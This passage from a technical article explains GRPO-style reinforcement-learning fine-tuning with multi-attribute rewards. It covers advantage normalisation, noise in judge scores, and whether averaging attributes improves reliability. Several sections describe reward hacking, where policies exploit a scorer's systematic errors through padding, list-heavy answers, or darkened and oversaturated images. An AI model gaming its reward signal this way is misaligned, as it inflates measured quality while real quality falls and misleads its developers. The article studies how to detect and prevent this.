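# Multi-attribute rewards in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of generative models

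## How a generative model is trained on a reward, and what decomposition is meant to fix

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning comes late in the training of a generative model, a program that writes text or draws pictures on request. In earlier stages, developers train the model to imitate existing material. In their survey of the methods that follow, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) explain that these methods are needed because pretraining reinforces all of its text equally, regardless of quality, so the resulting model does not distinguish outputs that people prefer from those they don't. In fine-tuning, the model produces outputs, an automatic scorer rates them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

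Usually the scorer returns one number per output, called a scalar reward. A multi-attribute reward starts with several numbers, each measuring one narrow property (an attribute), such as legible lettering in a picture or factual correctness in an answer. Most versions then combine these numbers into one before training. Proponents hope this will make training steadier and give people a reward they can inspect. Judging whether those hopes are justified requires knowing how an output's score changes the model.

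### One training step

The model under training goes by the name of policy: for a given prompt it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs. Much recent work updates the policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. A step begins with a prompt, to which the policy writes a whole group of G different answers. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question; 8 or 16 is more common. The scorer gives each answer a reward r, and the trainer converts the rewards into advantages:

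Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s, where s = √[ Σⱼ (rⱼ − r̄)² / (G − 1) ]

Here r̄ is the group's mean reward and s is its sample standard deviation. Suppose four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5, s is about 0.26, and the advantages are −1.16, −0.39, 0.39 and 1.16. The sign of an advantage shows whether the answer scored above or below the group's mean.

Publications differ on the divisor inside the square root. *DeepSeekMath* writes only "std" and doesn't specify the divisor. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues divide by G, while *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) divides by G − 1, as the formula above and all later worked examples do. The choice changes every advantage by about 13 percent with four answers but has little effect with 64.

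The mean is subtracted because a reward of 0.8 gives no reason to favor an answer if every other answer also got 0.8. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the answer also makes the update less erratic without changing its expected direction. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the group mean works as such a baseline up to a constant factor. Dividing by s puts easy and hard prompts on a comparable scale, though it can also magnify trivial differences in score.

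When all answers in a group get the same reward, every numerator is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. This is common when answers are marked only right or wrong. For Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of such groups at 44 percent when G is 8. Finer-grained scores would break many of these ties, but some of the resulting differences in reward would be noise.

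The trainer then adjusts the policy's parameters to raise the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer if the advantage is positive, and to lower it if the advantage is negative. In the standard version, all tokens of an answer share one advantage, so a false sentence in an otherwise good essay becomes more probable along with the rest. If the trainer reuses a batch of answers for several updates, GRPO also clips the ratio between new and old token probabilities to keep any one batch from changing the policy too much. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch.

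The last ingredient is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, typically the policy as it stood before this stage of training. For each token GRPO computes

D = π_ref/π − ln(π_ref/π) − 1

where π is the probability that the policy assigns to the token and π_ref the probability under the reference model. This is an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. If the two models agree, D is zero. If the policy has raised a token from 0.25 to 0.5, D is 0.19, and if it has raised one from 0.001 to 0.5, D is 5.2. The trainer multiplies D by a coefficient, 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, and subtracts the result from the objective. So modest shifts cost little, and the penalty bites when the policy starts to favour things that the reference model would almost never produce.

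Developers can change any part of this recipe. The developers of OLMo 3 and Magistral, two language models that Wang, Ramnath and colleagues cover, dropped both the KL penalty and the division by the group's standard deviation. Most researchers working on multi-attribute rewards still define their methods by how they differ from the original recipe.

Many image models start from random noise and remove it in stages. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scores only the finished image and applies that image's advantage to every denoising stage that led to it. The models it trains normally take these stages deterministically, so *Flow-GRPO* adds a little randomness at each one. This makes the images in a group vary and gives each stage a probability that training can raise or lower.

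### Where the scores come from

Everything in the step above rests on r, and people cannot rate every output of a training run by hand. One substitute is a reward model, a model trained on human ratings or comparisons to score outputs. In the usual procedure, people rank several answers to the same prompt and the developers break each ranking into pairs (four answers give six pairs). The Bradley–Terry model then links scores to choices. For a prompt x and two outputs a and b,

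P(a preferred to b) = σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A lead of one point corresponds to a 73 percent chance that a person prefers output a, and a lead of two points to 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −ln P for the output the person picked. The loss is 0.31 for a pair that the model ranks correctly by one point and 1.31 for a pair that it ranks wrongly by one point.

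The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding ten points to the score of every output for a prompt changes nothing, and a score's absolute level has no meaning on its own. Such scores suit GRPO well, because it also uses only differences within a group. Each comparison records little about the person's judgment. It doesn't include the reason for the choice, and, as Wang, Ramnath and colleagues point out, it counts the same whether the person found the choice obvious or could barely decide. As a result, PickScore, a reward model for images that Liu and colleagues use, returns one overall score that mixes fidelity to the prompt with visual quality.

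A judge is a general language or vision-language model that a developer prompts, without any such training, to score or compare outputs, often against a rubric (a written list of criteria). *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that researchers on reward models and researchers on evaluation metrics, including judges, are building much the same thing, a program that takes an output and returns a score for how good it is. The main difference it finds is that metrics tend to be specialised, whereas reward models tend to cover many abilities at once. On this view, training with a multi-attribute reward adopts the metric builders' practice of measuring one thing at a time.

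Ordinary code can compute the reward for some properties. Liu and colleagues reward legible lettering with r = max(1 − Nₑ/N, 0), where N is the number of characters in the requested text and Nₑ is the smallest number of single-character edits that would turn the rendered text into the requested text. A sign that should read BAKERY but reads BAKRY needs one edit for six characters, so it scores 0.83. They reward counting in a similar way, so an image with three cats instead of the requested four scores 0.75. Training on the lettering reward raised the lettering accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image model, from 59 to 92 percent. Training on a set of object-detection checks raised its accuracy on prompts about the number, colour and position of objects from 63 to 95 percent.

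Those large gains come from narrow, checkable properties. Code cannot check whether an answer is tactful or a picture is well composed. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, ran into this limit. According to Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, they trained reasoning with rule-based rewards alone, because they feared that the policy would exploit a neural reward model, and added reward models for helpfulness and safety in a later stage.

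### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when the measured reward rises but the quality it was meant to measure stays the same or falls. It happens because a scorer only approximates human judgment, and training pushes the policy toward whatever the scorer rates highly, including outputs it rates too highly.

With text, the mistakes are often superficial. *CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024) mentions lists and needlessly long answers. The damage is visible in images. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that when an image model was trained against the reward model UnifiedReward, its score climbed steadily while its pictures drifted into an unnaturally dark style. The same kind of training with another reward model, HPSv2, pushed the pictures toward oversaturated colours.

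Wang, Ramnath and colleagues describe a 2022 Anthropic experiment that shows how to detect the problem without inspecting any outputs. The researchers split their preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then fine-tuned policies against one reward model and scored them with the other. The two scores agreed early in training but diverged at high reward, where the reward model used for training scored the policy higher than the other did. Larger reward models were more resistant to this divergence.

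The KL penalty is the standard defence because it discourages outputs that the starting model would never produce. When Liu and colleagues trained against PickScore without the penalty, image quality held up but variety collapsed, which a score for single images cannot measure. With a suitable penalty, they reached the same high rewards and avoided this collapse, though training took longer. But the penalty limits how far the policy can move in any direction, good or bad, and does not correct flaws in the score itself.

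### The proposal to decompose the reward

Weisz, Goldenberg and Sluzhaev (2026) argue in *Dynamic Reward Synthesis via Contextually Weighted Objective Attribute Raters* that single-score automated evaluation gives a noisy reward, which can make training unstable and its improvements unpredictable. They propose splitting a high-level concept into discrete, objective attributes, rating each attribute separately, and weighting the ratings according to the context of the input. They claim that the resulting reward is more stable, easier to interpret and better aligned with specific goals.

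Their abstract commits them to no formula. The simplest reading is a weighted sum,

R(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ(x) · rₖ(x, y)

where rₖ is the score of output y on attribute k and the weight wₖ depends on the prompt x. Take two pictures, one with a score of 0.9 for lettering and 0.4 for composition, the other with 0.3 and 0.8. If the prompt asks for a bakery poster, weights of 0.7 on lettering and 0.3 on composition give the first picture 0.75 and the second 0.45. If it asks for a street market at dusk, where a shop sign or two may hang in the background, weights of 0.1 and 0.9 reverse the result exactly. (The numbers are invented. In practice someone has to choose the weights, or train a gating network to produce them from the prompt.)

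Part of this is already routine. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation, users of its widely available training library can pass in a list of reward functions, which the library adds up, with fixed weights if the user supplies them. A function may also return no score for prompts it does not fit, and the library then leaves it out of the sum, which is a crude kind of weighting by context. Research on the subject also predates the disclosure. *Rewards-in-Context* (2024) fine-tuned language models on several rewards at once. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built a reward model with several objectives. Gupta and colleagues generated criteria to suit each context.

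The disclosure appeared on April 7, 2026, on Technical Disclosure Commons, a website that the company bepress runs at Google's request. According to the site's *Frequently Asked Questions*, many documents there are defensive publications, which a company or an individual publishes so that nobody else can patent the idea afterwards. Publishing is free, and the upload date becomes the publication date. A defensive publication only has to describe the idea. The abstract reports no experiment, lists no attributes and gives no rule for the weights, so its claims are best read as hypotheses that other people's experiments may or may not support.

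### Three things that "stable" can mean

The first of those claims, about stability, is also the vaguest. Weisz and colleagues identify unstable training as the problem and propose a more stable reward signal as the solution, but a stable reward signal is not the same as stable training. Wang, Li and colleagues likewise use the term for both the advantages within a group and training as a whole. The term covers at least three properties, and an experiment on one may have no bearing on the others.

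Score repeatability means that the same output gets the same score when the scorer judges it again. This is easy to test without any training, by scoring a fixed set of outputs twice and comparing the scores. Training stability means that training improves steadily, without collapse, and similarly across repeated runs. Testing it requires several complete runs from different random starts. Resistance to reward hacking means that the measured reward keeps tracking real quality as training increases that reward. Testing it requires a measure that training did not use, such as human raters or the held-out reward model in Anthropic's experiment.

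A scorer can have one of these properties and lack another. One of Hugging Face's example reward functions returns the length of an answer. It is perfectly repeatable but would be useless as a measure of quality, since the policy could keep raising it by padding. In the UnifiedReward run, the reward rose steadily while the pictures became dark, so a researcher who looked only at the training curve would have called the run stable. A noisy judge can still provide a usable signal if its errors are random and independent, because they can partly cancel over thousands of outputs, whereas even a small error in a consistent direction gives the policy something to exploit.

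## How noise in a score reaches the model, and when averaging attributes reduces it

A score can be modeled as an output's real quality plus an error. GRPO uses only the differences between the scores of outputs for the same prompt, so an error reaches the model only if it differs between those outputs.

### Sources of error in a single score

A judge generates its score by sampling tokens, so the same answer may get a 7 on one call and an 8 on the next. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, 29 tasks with two fixed answers each and asked 50 times which answer was better. On average, 13.6 percent of the calls went against the judge's majority verdict. About half the tasks had almost no reversals, and the rest averaged 23.6 percent. Setting the temperature (the amount of randomness in sampling) to zero reduced the rate to 2.8 percent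 for one judge and 7.9 percent for the other. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning reversed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

The same judges also scored each answer alone on a scale from 1 to 10. Repeated scores for one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6, while the average scores of the two competing answers differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yagubyan puts the reliability of a single score, the share of its variance that reflects real differences, at 0.58 and 0.77. But those figures are for answers across 29 different tasks, whereas GRPO compares answers to one prompt, which differ less in quality but are scored with just as much noise. The variance between two answers whose true scores differ by 0.36 is 0.065, and the noise variance is about 0.36, so the reliability is about 0.15. The study is small and the judges are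 old models. Yagubyan also deliberately chose pairs of good answers that were close in quality, though answers from one model to one prompt are often close in quality too.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) reports the measurement that most resembles scoring a training group. A judge scored eight outputs for each of 39 tables, scoring each output three times. All three scores agreed for 68.6 percent of the outputs, and in the worst case they lay 25 points apart. The set of top-scoring outputs was the same all three times for only 41 percent of the tables. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among rankings from 0 to 1, averaged 0.36. Three random rankings would average 0.33, so the judge ranked the eight outputs barely more consistently than chance, although the many tied scores make that comparison rough.

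Judges are much more consistent on some other tasks. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions whose answers are lists, had a judge score 9,045 answers from each of three models five times. Between 86 and 90 percent of the answers got the same score every time. This is encouraging for decomposition, whose proponents have in mind narrow questions like whether a fact is correct. *Rating Roulette* (2025) is less encouraging, because over three runs its judges were fairly consistent in rating a summary's coherence but very inconsistent in rating its fluency, which is just as narrow a question. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations, the most consistent of three judges gave the same verdict on all three runs in 61 percent of cases.

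Benchmark averages can be stable even when individual scores are noisy. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, repeated its judging ten times on 200 items per task and found that the confidence intervals for mean scores were at most 0.021 wide. Errors on individual items partly cancel in an average over 200 of them, but GRPO turns each score into an advantage before any such averaging.

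A coarse scale adds further errors. Suppose four answers deserve 7.4, 7.6, 7.9 and 8.1, and the judge gives whole numbers. The scores are then 7, 8, 8 and 8, and the advantages are −1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Rounding has widened the 0.2 gap between the two weakest answers to a full point and erased the 0.5 gap between the second-weakest and the best. Adding up several attribute scores gives a finer scale, but it can produce other ties. As *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) points out, a points total cannot distinguish two answers that meet different criteria worth the same number of points.

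Scores also tend to bunch together. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained language-model agents on open-ended tasks such as travel planning and found that, as the policy improved, the scores within a group came to fall between roughly 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1. Judges are least accurate on such close cases. *Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested a 27-billion-parameter vision-language model on pairs of pictures that people had scored on a five-point scale. Before any training as a judge, the model ordered 95 percent of the pairs correctly when the human scores differed by more than half a point, but only 74 percent of all pairs.

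The last source of error is systematic bias, a preference for some irrelevant property of the output. GPT-4o-mini favoured the answer labelled as first in 21 of Yagubyan's 29 tasks, but those answers also came from GPT-4o-mini, so it may have been favouring its own style. Re-scoring does not expose this kind of bias, because the bias recurs on every call. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore evaluates a judge's self-consistency separately from its agreement with people. All of the error in HPSv2, the image reward model that pushed pictures toward oversaturated colours, is systematic, because the model computes its score without sampling and always gives the same picture the same score.

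### What division by the standard deviation does

Four answers that score 7.00, 7.01, 7.01 and 7.02 have a standard deviation of 0.008. Four that score 4, 7, 7 and 10 have a standard deviation of 2.45. GRPO gives both groups the same advantages: −1.22, 0, 0 and 1.22.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* includes a short proof that this happens with any change of scale. If a trainer replaces every score r in a group with α + βr, where β is positive, the mean r̄ becomes α + βr̄ and the standard deviation s becomes βs. Subtracting the mean removes α, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels β. Many implementations add a tiny constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, but it only matters if s is about as small as the constant.

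The effect on the model follows from the policy gradient, the direction in which the trainer moves the parameters. Without the clipping and the KL penalty, the gradient for one prompt x and its answers y₁ to y_G is

g = (1/G) Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ln π(yᵢ | x) = (1/s) · (1/G) Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ln π(yᵢ | x)

Here ∇ln π(yᵢ | x) is the parameter change that would raise the probability of answer yᵢ fastest. Because s is the same for the whole group, 1/s factors out of the sum and multiplies every raw score gap. This multiplier is about 122 for the tight group in the example and 0.41 for the wide one, so a gap of 0.01 points counts about 300 times as much in the tight group.

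In a tight group, the gaps between scores shrink along with s, so dividing by s does not cause enormous updates. With the G − 1 divisor, the squared advantages of any group add up to exactly G − 1, unless all scores are tied. So a group whose answers hardly differ gets the same total weight as a group with one excellent answer and one terrible one. Whether this is harmful depends on what the small differences consist of. If a code-based checker measures them exactly, amplifying them may even be useful.

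The reliability of scores within a group is T/(T + E), where T is the variance of the true values and E is the variance of the errors. As the answers to a prompt become more alike, T falls while E stays the same or grows, so reliability falls. When T equals E, half of the variance that GRPO normalises is error. When T is a ninth of E, nine tenths of it is error, but the normalised advantages are just as large. Zhang and colleagues show an example from training in which the noise over repeated scorings was comparable to the spread of scores within the group. That spread includes the noise, so little of it can have come from real differences between the answers.

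What the model learns from amplified error depends on whether the error is random. Over N groups, random errors add up in proportion to √N, whereas a consistent bias adds up in proportion to N. If the bias is one twentieth the size of the typical random error in a group, then after 10,000 groups the random errors total about 100 units and the bias totals 500, where one unit is the typical random error in a group. Only a consistent bias therefore produces a steady drift in one direction. Amplified random noise makes training slow and erratic, and it can stop progress altogether, as Zhang and colleagues say happened with their agents.

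Leaving out the division is the direct way to stop the amplification. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) gives the formula for a variant called Dr. GRPO, in which the advantage is r − r̄. The tight group then gets advantages of −0.01, 0, 0 and 0.01 and has almost no influence, while the wide group gets −3, 0, 0 and 3. However, prompts with widely spread scores then dominate training, and the choice of scale matters again. *Anchoring Values in Temporal and Group Dimensions for Flow Matching Model Alignment* (2025) criticizes purely relative advantages more generally, because they are similar for a group of bad pictures and a group of good ones if the gaps are similar, and they vanish once all rewards are equal. It instead makes the advantage depend more on the absolute reward as the differences within a group disappear.

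### Pref-GRPO and the "illusory advantage"

Wang, Li and colleagues attribute the dark and oversaturated pictures in their training runs to this amplification, which they call an "illusory advantage". The reward model gives similar pictures nearly identical scores, division by a small s turns the trivial gaps into large advantages, and training pushes the policy toward whatever produced the gaps. They fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev, an open image model, on 5,000 prompts with eight pictures per prompt. The run with HPSv2 as the reward model collapsed at around step 160, whereas the UnifiedReward run deteriorated more gradually. HPSv2 also gave more tightly clustered scores, which means stronger amplification, so its earlier failure fits their explanation, although the comparison covers only two scorers.

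Their remedy, Pref-GRPO, uses a reward model that compares two pictures instead of scoring one. It compares every pair in the group, and each picture's reward is its win rate:

wᵢ = (number of pictures that picture i beats) / (G − 1)

The trainer then computes advantages from the win rates in the usual way. A group of eight pictures needs 28 comparisons. In a timing test, the comparisons raised the time for computing rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step with eight pictures per group, and from 5 to 22 seconds with 16.

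The table shows the resulting models' scores. UniGenBench is the team's own benchmark, in which Gemini-2.5-Pro checks one to five explicit points for each of 600 prompts. Its verdicts matched the majority of five human annotators on 83 percent of 400 sampled checks. GenEval and T2I-CompBench also test whether pictures match their prompts, and PickScore estimates human preference. Higher scores are better throughout.

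| Reward in training | UniGenBench | GenEval | T2I-CompBench | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original FLUX.1-dev) | 61.3 | 62.9 | 48.2 | 22.42 |
| HPSv2 score | 58.8 | 59.3 | 46.8 | 22.62 |
| HPSv2 score + CLIP score | 61.8 | 64.9 | 49.2 | 22.61 |
| UnifiedReward score | 63.6 | 67.3 | 50.2 | 22.88 |
| Win rates computed from UnifiedReward scores | 64.3 | 68.1 | not given | 22.91 |
| Pairwise win rates (Pref-GRPO) | 69.5 | 70.5 | 51.9 | 23.02 |
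| Pairwise win rates, 10% of verdicts flipped | 67.9 | 70.1 | 51.0 | 22.90 |

Pref-GRPO came first on every measure. Its largest gains over the UnifiedReward run were in rendering text (47.1 against 34.4) and in prompts that require logical reasoning (44.1 against 32.1), and the sample pictures kept the look of the original model. Flipping a random tenth of the verdicts during training reduced performance only slightly. This fits the arithmetic above, since random flips largely cancel, but it does not show how well the method would work if a tenth of the verdicts were wrong in the same direction.

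Wang, Li and colleagues argue that win rates help because they spread out between 0 and 1 and so have a larger variance than raw scores. This explanation is less convincing than the success itself, because GRPO divides win rates by their standard deviation too, which cancels the larger spread. In the tight group from before, answers scoring 7.00, 7.01, 7.01 and 7.02 have win rates of 0, 0.33, 0.33 and 1 if a tie counts as a win for neither, and advantages of −0.99, −0.20, −0.20 and 1.39. Answers scoring 4, 7, 7 and 10 have exactly the same win rates and advantages. Ranking counts a tiny difference as a full win, so it can magnify small differences just as normalising scores does.

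In the most informative row of the table, the reward is a win rate computed from UnifiedReward scores. That run kept the original scorer and changed only the form of the reward. It substantially reduced the drift toward dark pictures, and the team concludes that relative comparison is the key stabilising factor. But on UniGenBench it gained only 0.7 of the 5.8 points that separate the original UnifiedReward run from Pref-GRPO. The other 5.1 came with the switch to UnifiedReward-Think, a different reward model built to compare pictures. The table gives one figure per method, with no spread over repeated runs, so the 0.7-point gain could be partly due to chance.

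Converting the same scores into win rates doesn't change which picture ranks highest, but it may have reduced the darkening by changing how outliers are treated. In a group of eight, a picture that scores far above seven equal ones can have an advantage of up to 2.47, whereas the winner of a strict ranking gets 1.43. If the darkest picture in a group sometimes got an unusually high score, ranking would have limited its influence. This is a guess, but it fits both the reduced drift and the small gain on the benchmarks.

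The evidence in *Pref-GRPO* that the hacking has stopped consists of sample pictures and automatic scores, but the scores disagree about the HPSv2 run. All three benchmarks of how well pictures match their prompts put the HPSv2-trained model below the original. PickScore and two other picture-quality scorers, none of them used in training, rated it above the original, even though its pictures were oversaturated.

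*GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) traces the same symptoms to a different part of the algorithm, GRPO's clipping. Clipping is meant to stop a good output from contributing to training once an update has made it sufficiently more probable, and a bad output once an update has made it sufficiently less probable. For image models, clipping applies to the ratio between the new and old probability of each denoising stage. The expected logarithm of that ratio is −‖Δμ‖²/(2σ²Δt), where Δμ is the change in the picture that the model predicts for the stage and σ²Δt is the variance of the added randomness. This can never be positive, so the ratios tend to fall below 1. Good pictures therefore rarely reach the upper limit at which clipping takes effect, while bad pictures reach the lower limit more easily. As a result, clipping limits how strongly training discourages bad pictures but does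 little to limit how strongly it encourages good ones.

Their remedy standardises the ratios and balances the gradients across denoising stages, without changing the scorer or the division by s. In their tests, with rewards for lettering, composition and PickScore, the training reward reached a comparable level while a separate measure of quality held steady instead of declining. If repairing the clipping can prevent that decline, clustered scores can't be the whole explanation for reward hacking in image models. The two accounts are still compatible, because normalisation amplifies a small bias and broken clipping lets the policy follow it too far. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, adds another account, in which the policy finds kinds of pictures about which the reward model is highly uncertain and gets inflated scores for them. All of these accounts depend on the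 scorer making consistent errors.

### When averaging attributes helps

The usual argument for splitting a reward into attributes is that errors in the attribute scores cancel out when the trainer averages them. A short calculation, which is not from any of these publications, shows when this is true.

Suppose a judge scores K attributes of each answer in a group. For every attribute, the true values have variance T and the errors have variance E, and errors are unrelated to true values. Let a be the correlation between the true values of any two attributes, and b the correlation between their errors. The average of K quantities with equal variance V and mutual correlation c has variance V[1 + (K − 1)c]/K. Applying this to the true values and to the errors, and dividing one by the other, gives the signal-to-noise ratio of the average score:

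(T/E) · [1 + (K − 1)a] / [1 + (K − 1)b]

A ratio of q corresponds to a reliability of q/(1 + q). In the formula, averaging shrinks the real differences as well as the errors, which the usual argument leaves out. An accurate but rude answer and a polite but wrong one may have the same average, however well the judge scored each attribute. With four attributes and T equal to E, the reliabilities are as follows.

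| What the trainer averages | a | b | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a single score) | – | – | 0.50 |
| Four attributes, related true values, independent errors | 0.5 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Four attributes, everything independent | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Four attributes, related true values, equally related errors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Four attributes, independent true values, related errors | 0 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
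| The overall question asked four times, independent errors | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |

Averaging four attributes can raise reliability, leave it unchanged or lower it. It raises reliability when the errors are less correlated than the true values. The last row is the right baseline, because asking the overall question four times takes as many calls as asking four narrow ones. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, the narrow questions would match that baseline if their error variance were 37.5 percent lower than that of the overall question.

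That comparison somewhat favors the overall score, because it assumes that overall quality varies as much within a group as each attribute does. If overall quality is defined as the average of the four attributes, it varies less, with a variance of T(1 + 3a)/4. Four calls for the overall score, with independent errors of variance E, then have a signal-to-noise ratio of (T/E)(1 + 3a), the same as four narrow questions with independent errors. At a = 0.5 both reach 0.71. Splitting the question therefore helps only if the judge answers the narrow questions more accurately, or if their errors overlap less than the errors of repeated overall judgments do.

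The second of these could matter a lot, because repeated judgments share their biases. If overall quality again has variance T, and half of the error variance recurs on every call, asking four times gives a reliability of 0.62 instead of 0.80, and no number of repetitions can raise it above 0.67. Four attributes with a = 0.5 and independent errors still reach 0.71. This is the best case for a multi-attribute reward. For example, a judge whose overall score favours long answers might not favour them when asked only whether a date is correct.

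But the same judge often scores all the attributes, so a bias may affect all of them. If a long answer gets 0.3 extra points on each of four attributes, it gets 0.3 extra points on their average. Averaging shrinks the random errors and the unrelated true differences, so the shared bias makes up more of the remaining variation, and the trainer's normalisation can then amplify it. The combined HPSv2 and CLIP run in *Pref-GRPO* is a small practical test with two separate scorers. CLIP measures how well a picture matches a text, and adding its score to HPSv2's reduced the oversaturation but did not eliminate it.

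The correlations between attribute scores are not enough to determine which case applies. The correlation between two observed scores is (aT + bE)/(T + E). When T equals E, this is 0.25 both when only the true values are correlated (a = 0.5, b = 0) and when only the errors are (a = 0, b = 0.5), but the reliability is 0.71 in the first case and 0.29 in the second. Separating true values from errors requires other data, such as human ratings of the same outputs. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) takes this approach for panels of judges. In tests of eight models, it measures the correlation between the judges' errors alongside accuracy and bias.

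The calculation assumes equal weights and equal variances. Normalising each attribute separately before adding them would amplify the noise in a nearly constant attribute, just as GRPO amplifies the noise in a group whose rewards are nearly equal.

### Remedies that keep one overall score

In Yagubyan's data, a single overall comparison had an 87 percent chance of matching the majority verdict of 50 comparisons. Three comparisons raised this to about 90 percent and eleven to 95 percent, but the less stable half of the tasks needed 15 to reach 90 percent. Repeated overall judgments are the standard that averaging attributes has to meet, but in training they multiply the number of judge calls for every group, and most of the benefit comes from the first few. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* uses the mean of three scores from 0 to 100, which also gives a finer scale than a single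 whole number. Repetition does not reduce a recurring bias unless the developer changes something between calls, such as the order of the answers.

Comparisons can work better than separate scores because the judge sees both outputs at once and doesn't have to keep the same standard from one call to the next. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) reports that judging a whole group together reduced the variance of repeated rewards from 0.026 to 0.016. This reduction is hard to interpret without knowing how much the rewards differed between outputs, because a judge could also lower the variance by giving all its rewards in a narrower range, which GRPO would widen again. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) maps each output's rank within the group to a fixed interval from 0 to 1. This protects training from shifts in the reward model's scale but discards any information about how much better the winner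 was.

The number of judge calls needed to compare every pair grows with the square of the group size, so Zhang and colleagues run a knockout tournament instead. They first compare each answer with one the policy generated without random sampling, then use the results to seed the bracket so that strong answers do not meet in an early round. A group of eight takes 14 comparisons instead of 28. They run each comparison in both orders and add the scores to offset a judge's preference for the first or second position. They report that the tournament ranks answers almost as accurately as comparing all pairs, and that agents trained with it outperformed those trained with ordinary GRPO.

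*Tournament-GRPO* (2026) compares ways of judging long-form writing. Its tournaments used 21 judge calls per prompt, while comparing all pairs used 28. The tournaments also cut training time from 89 to 68 hours and gave a final score 6 points higher, so more comparisons don't guarantee a better result. Designs that scored each text separately did worst, averaging 39 points. One of them made a separate call for every criterion in the rubric, so in this experiment splitting the question did not make up for judging each text in isolation.

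A pipeline can also remove sampling noise without further calls to the judge. Before a judge writes a score, it computes a probability for every possible score. Most pipelines keep only the written score, but they could use these probabilities to calculate the expected score instead. Suppose the judge assigns probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 to scores of 3, 4 and 5 for one picture, and 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for another. The expected scores are 3.8 and 4.2. The most probable written score is 4 for both, which would leave the pictures tied, and scores sampled for either picture would have a standard deviation of 0.6. If the judge writes out its reasoning first, some variation remains in the expected score, because different reasoning leads to different probabilities.

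*RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) shows a vision-language model two pictures and a list of criteria, asks whether one picture is better than the other, and uses the probability of "yes" as the reward. To test each part of this design, people rated how well the resulting pictures matched their prompts. FLUX.1-dev scored 70.8 when trained on a conventional reward model that outputs a number, 71.6 with the probability of "yes" for a single picture, and 73.0 with a reference picture added for comparison. For Seedream 3.0, a stronger image model, the corresponding scores were 80.7, 81.0 and 81.6. The comparison contributed more than the switch to probabilities on FLUX.1-dev, and both effects were small on Seedream.

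The size of the reward model mattered much more. Seedream's score rose from 74.9 with a 1-billion-parameter reward model to 84.8 with a 26-billion-parameter one. Wu and colleagues also observed that rewards from larger models kept a higher variance late in training. They interpreted this as resistance to reward hacking, because a collapsed policy produces uniformly high-scoring pictures. A noisy reward model would also produce high variance, so the human ratings are better evidence.

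Jin and colleagues built Z-Reward around expected scores. A large "teacher" judge reasons about a picture before scoring it, and a smaller "student" learns to reproduce the teacher's score probabilities in one token instead of about 750. On pairs of pictures with human ratings, the teacher picked the preferred picture 89.6 percent of the time and the student 88.6 percent. When they trained judges by reinforcement learning, rewards computed from expected scores gave more accurate judges than rewards computed from the written score. Neither *Z-Reward* nor *RewardDance* tests how expected scores affect an image model trained with GRPO, because both teams train the image model by backpropagating the reward's gradient through it, with no group and no division by a standard deviation.

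Z-Reward also shows that a developer can use expected scores and decomposition together. The student gives separate expected scores for fidelity to the prompt, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility, and Jin and colleagues combine the four into one reward. In a blind comparison on 400 prompts, the share of prompts on which people preferred the picture from the model trained with this reward was 41.3 percentage points higher than the share on which they preferred the original model's. The comparison did not include a model trained on a single overall score, so we cannot tell from it how much of the gain came from scoring the four attributes separately.

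## Choosing attributes and scoring them

Whether splitting a reward makes it more reliable depends on which attributes a developer chooses and on what produces the scores.

Developers usually start from why people prefer one output to another. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, proposed that the helpfulness of a chatbot's answer depends on its correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Human annotators rated 37,120 answers on these four attributes and on overall helpfulness. In a linear regression, the four attributes accounted for 73 percent of the variance in helpfulness, and the rest reflects rating noise and whatever the list omits. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) analyses the reasons annotators wrote after comparing two answers. Of these, 90.1 percent mention factors close to the HelpSteer attributes and only 5.9 percent mention style. Style may have influenced the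 annotators without their noticing, since earlier research had found that it substantially affects human judgments.

### Four ways to produce a score

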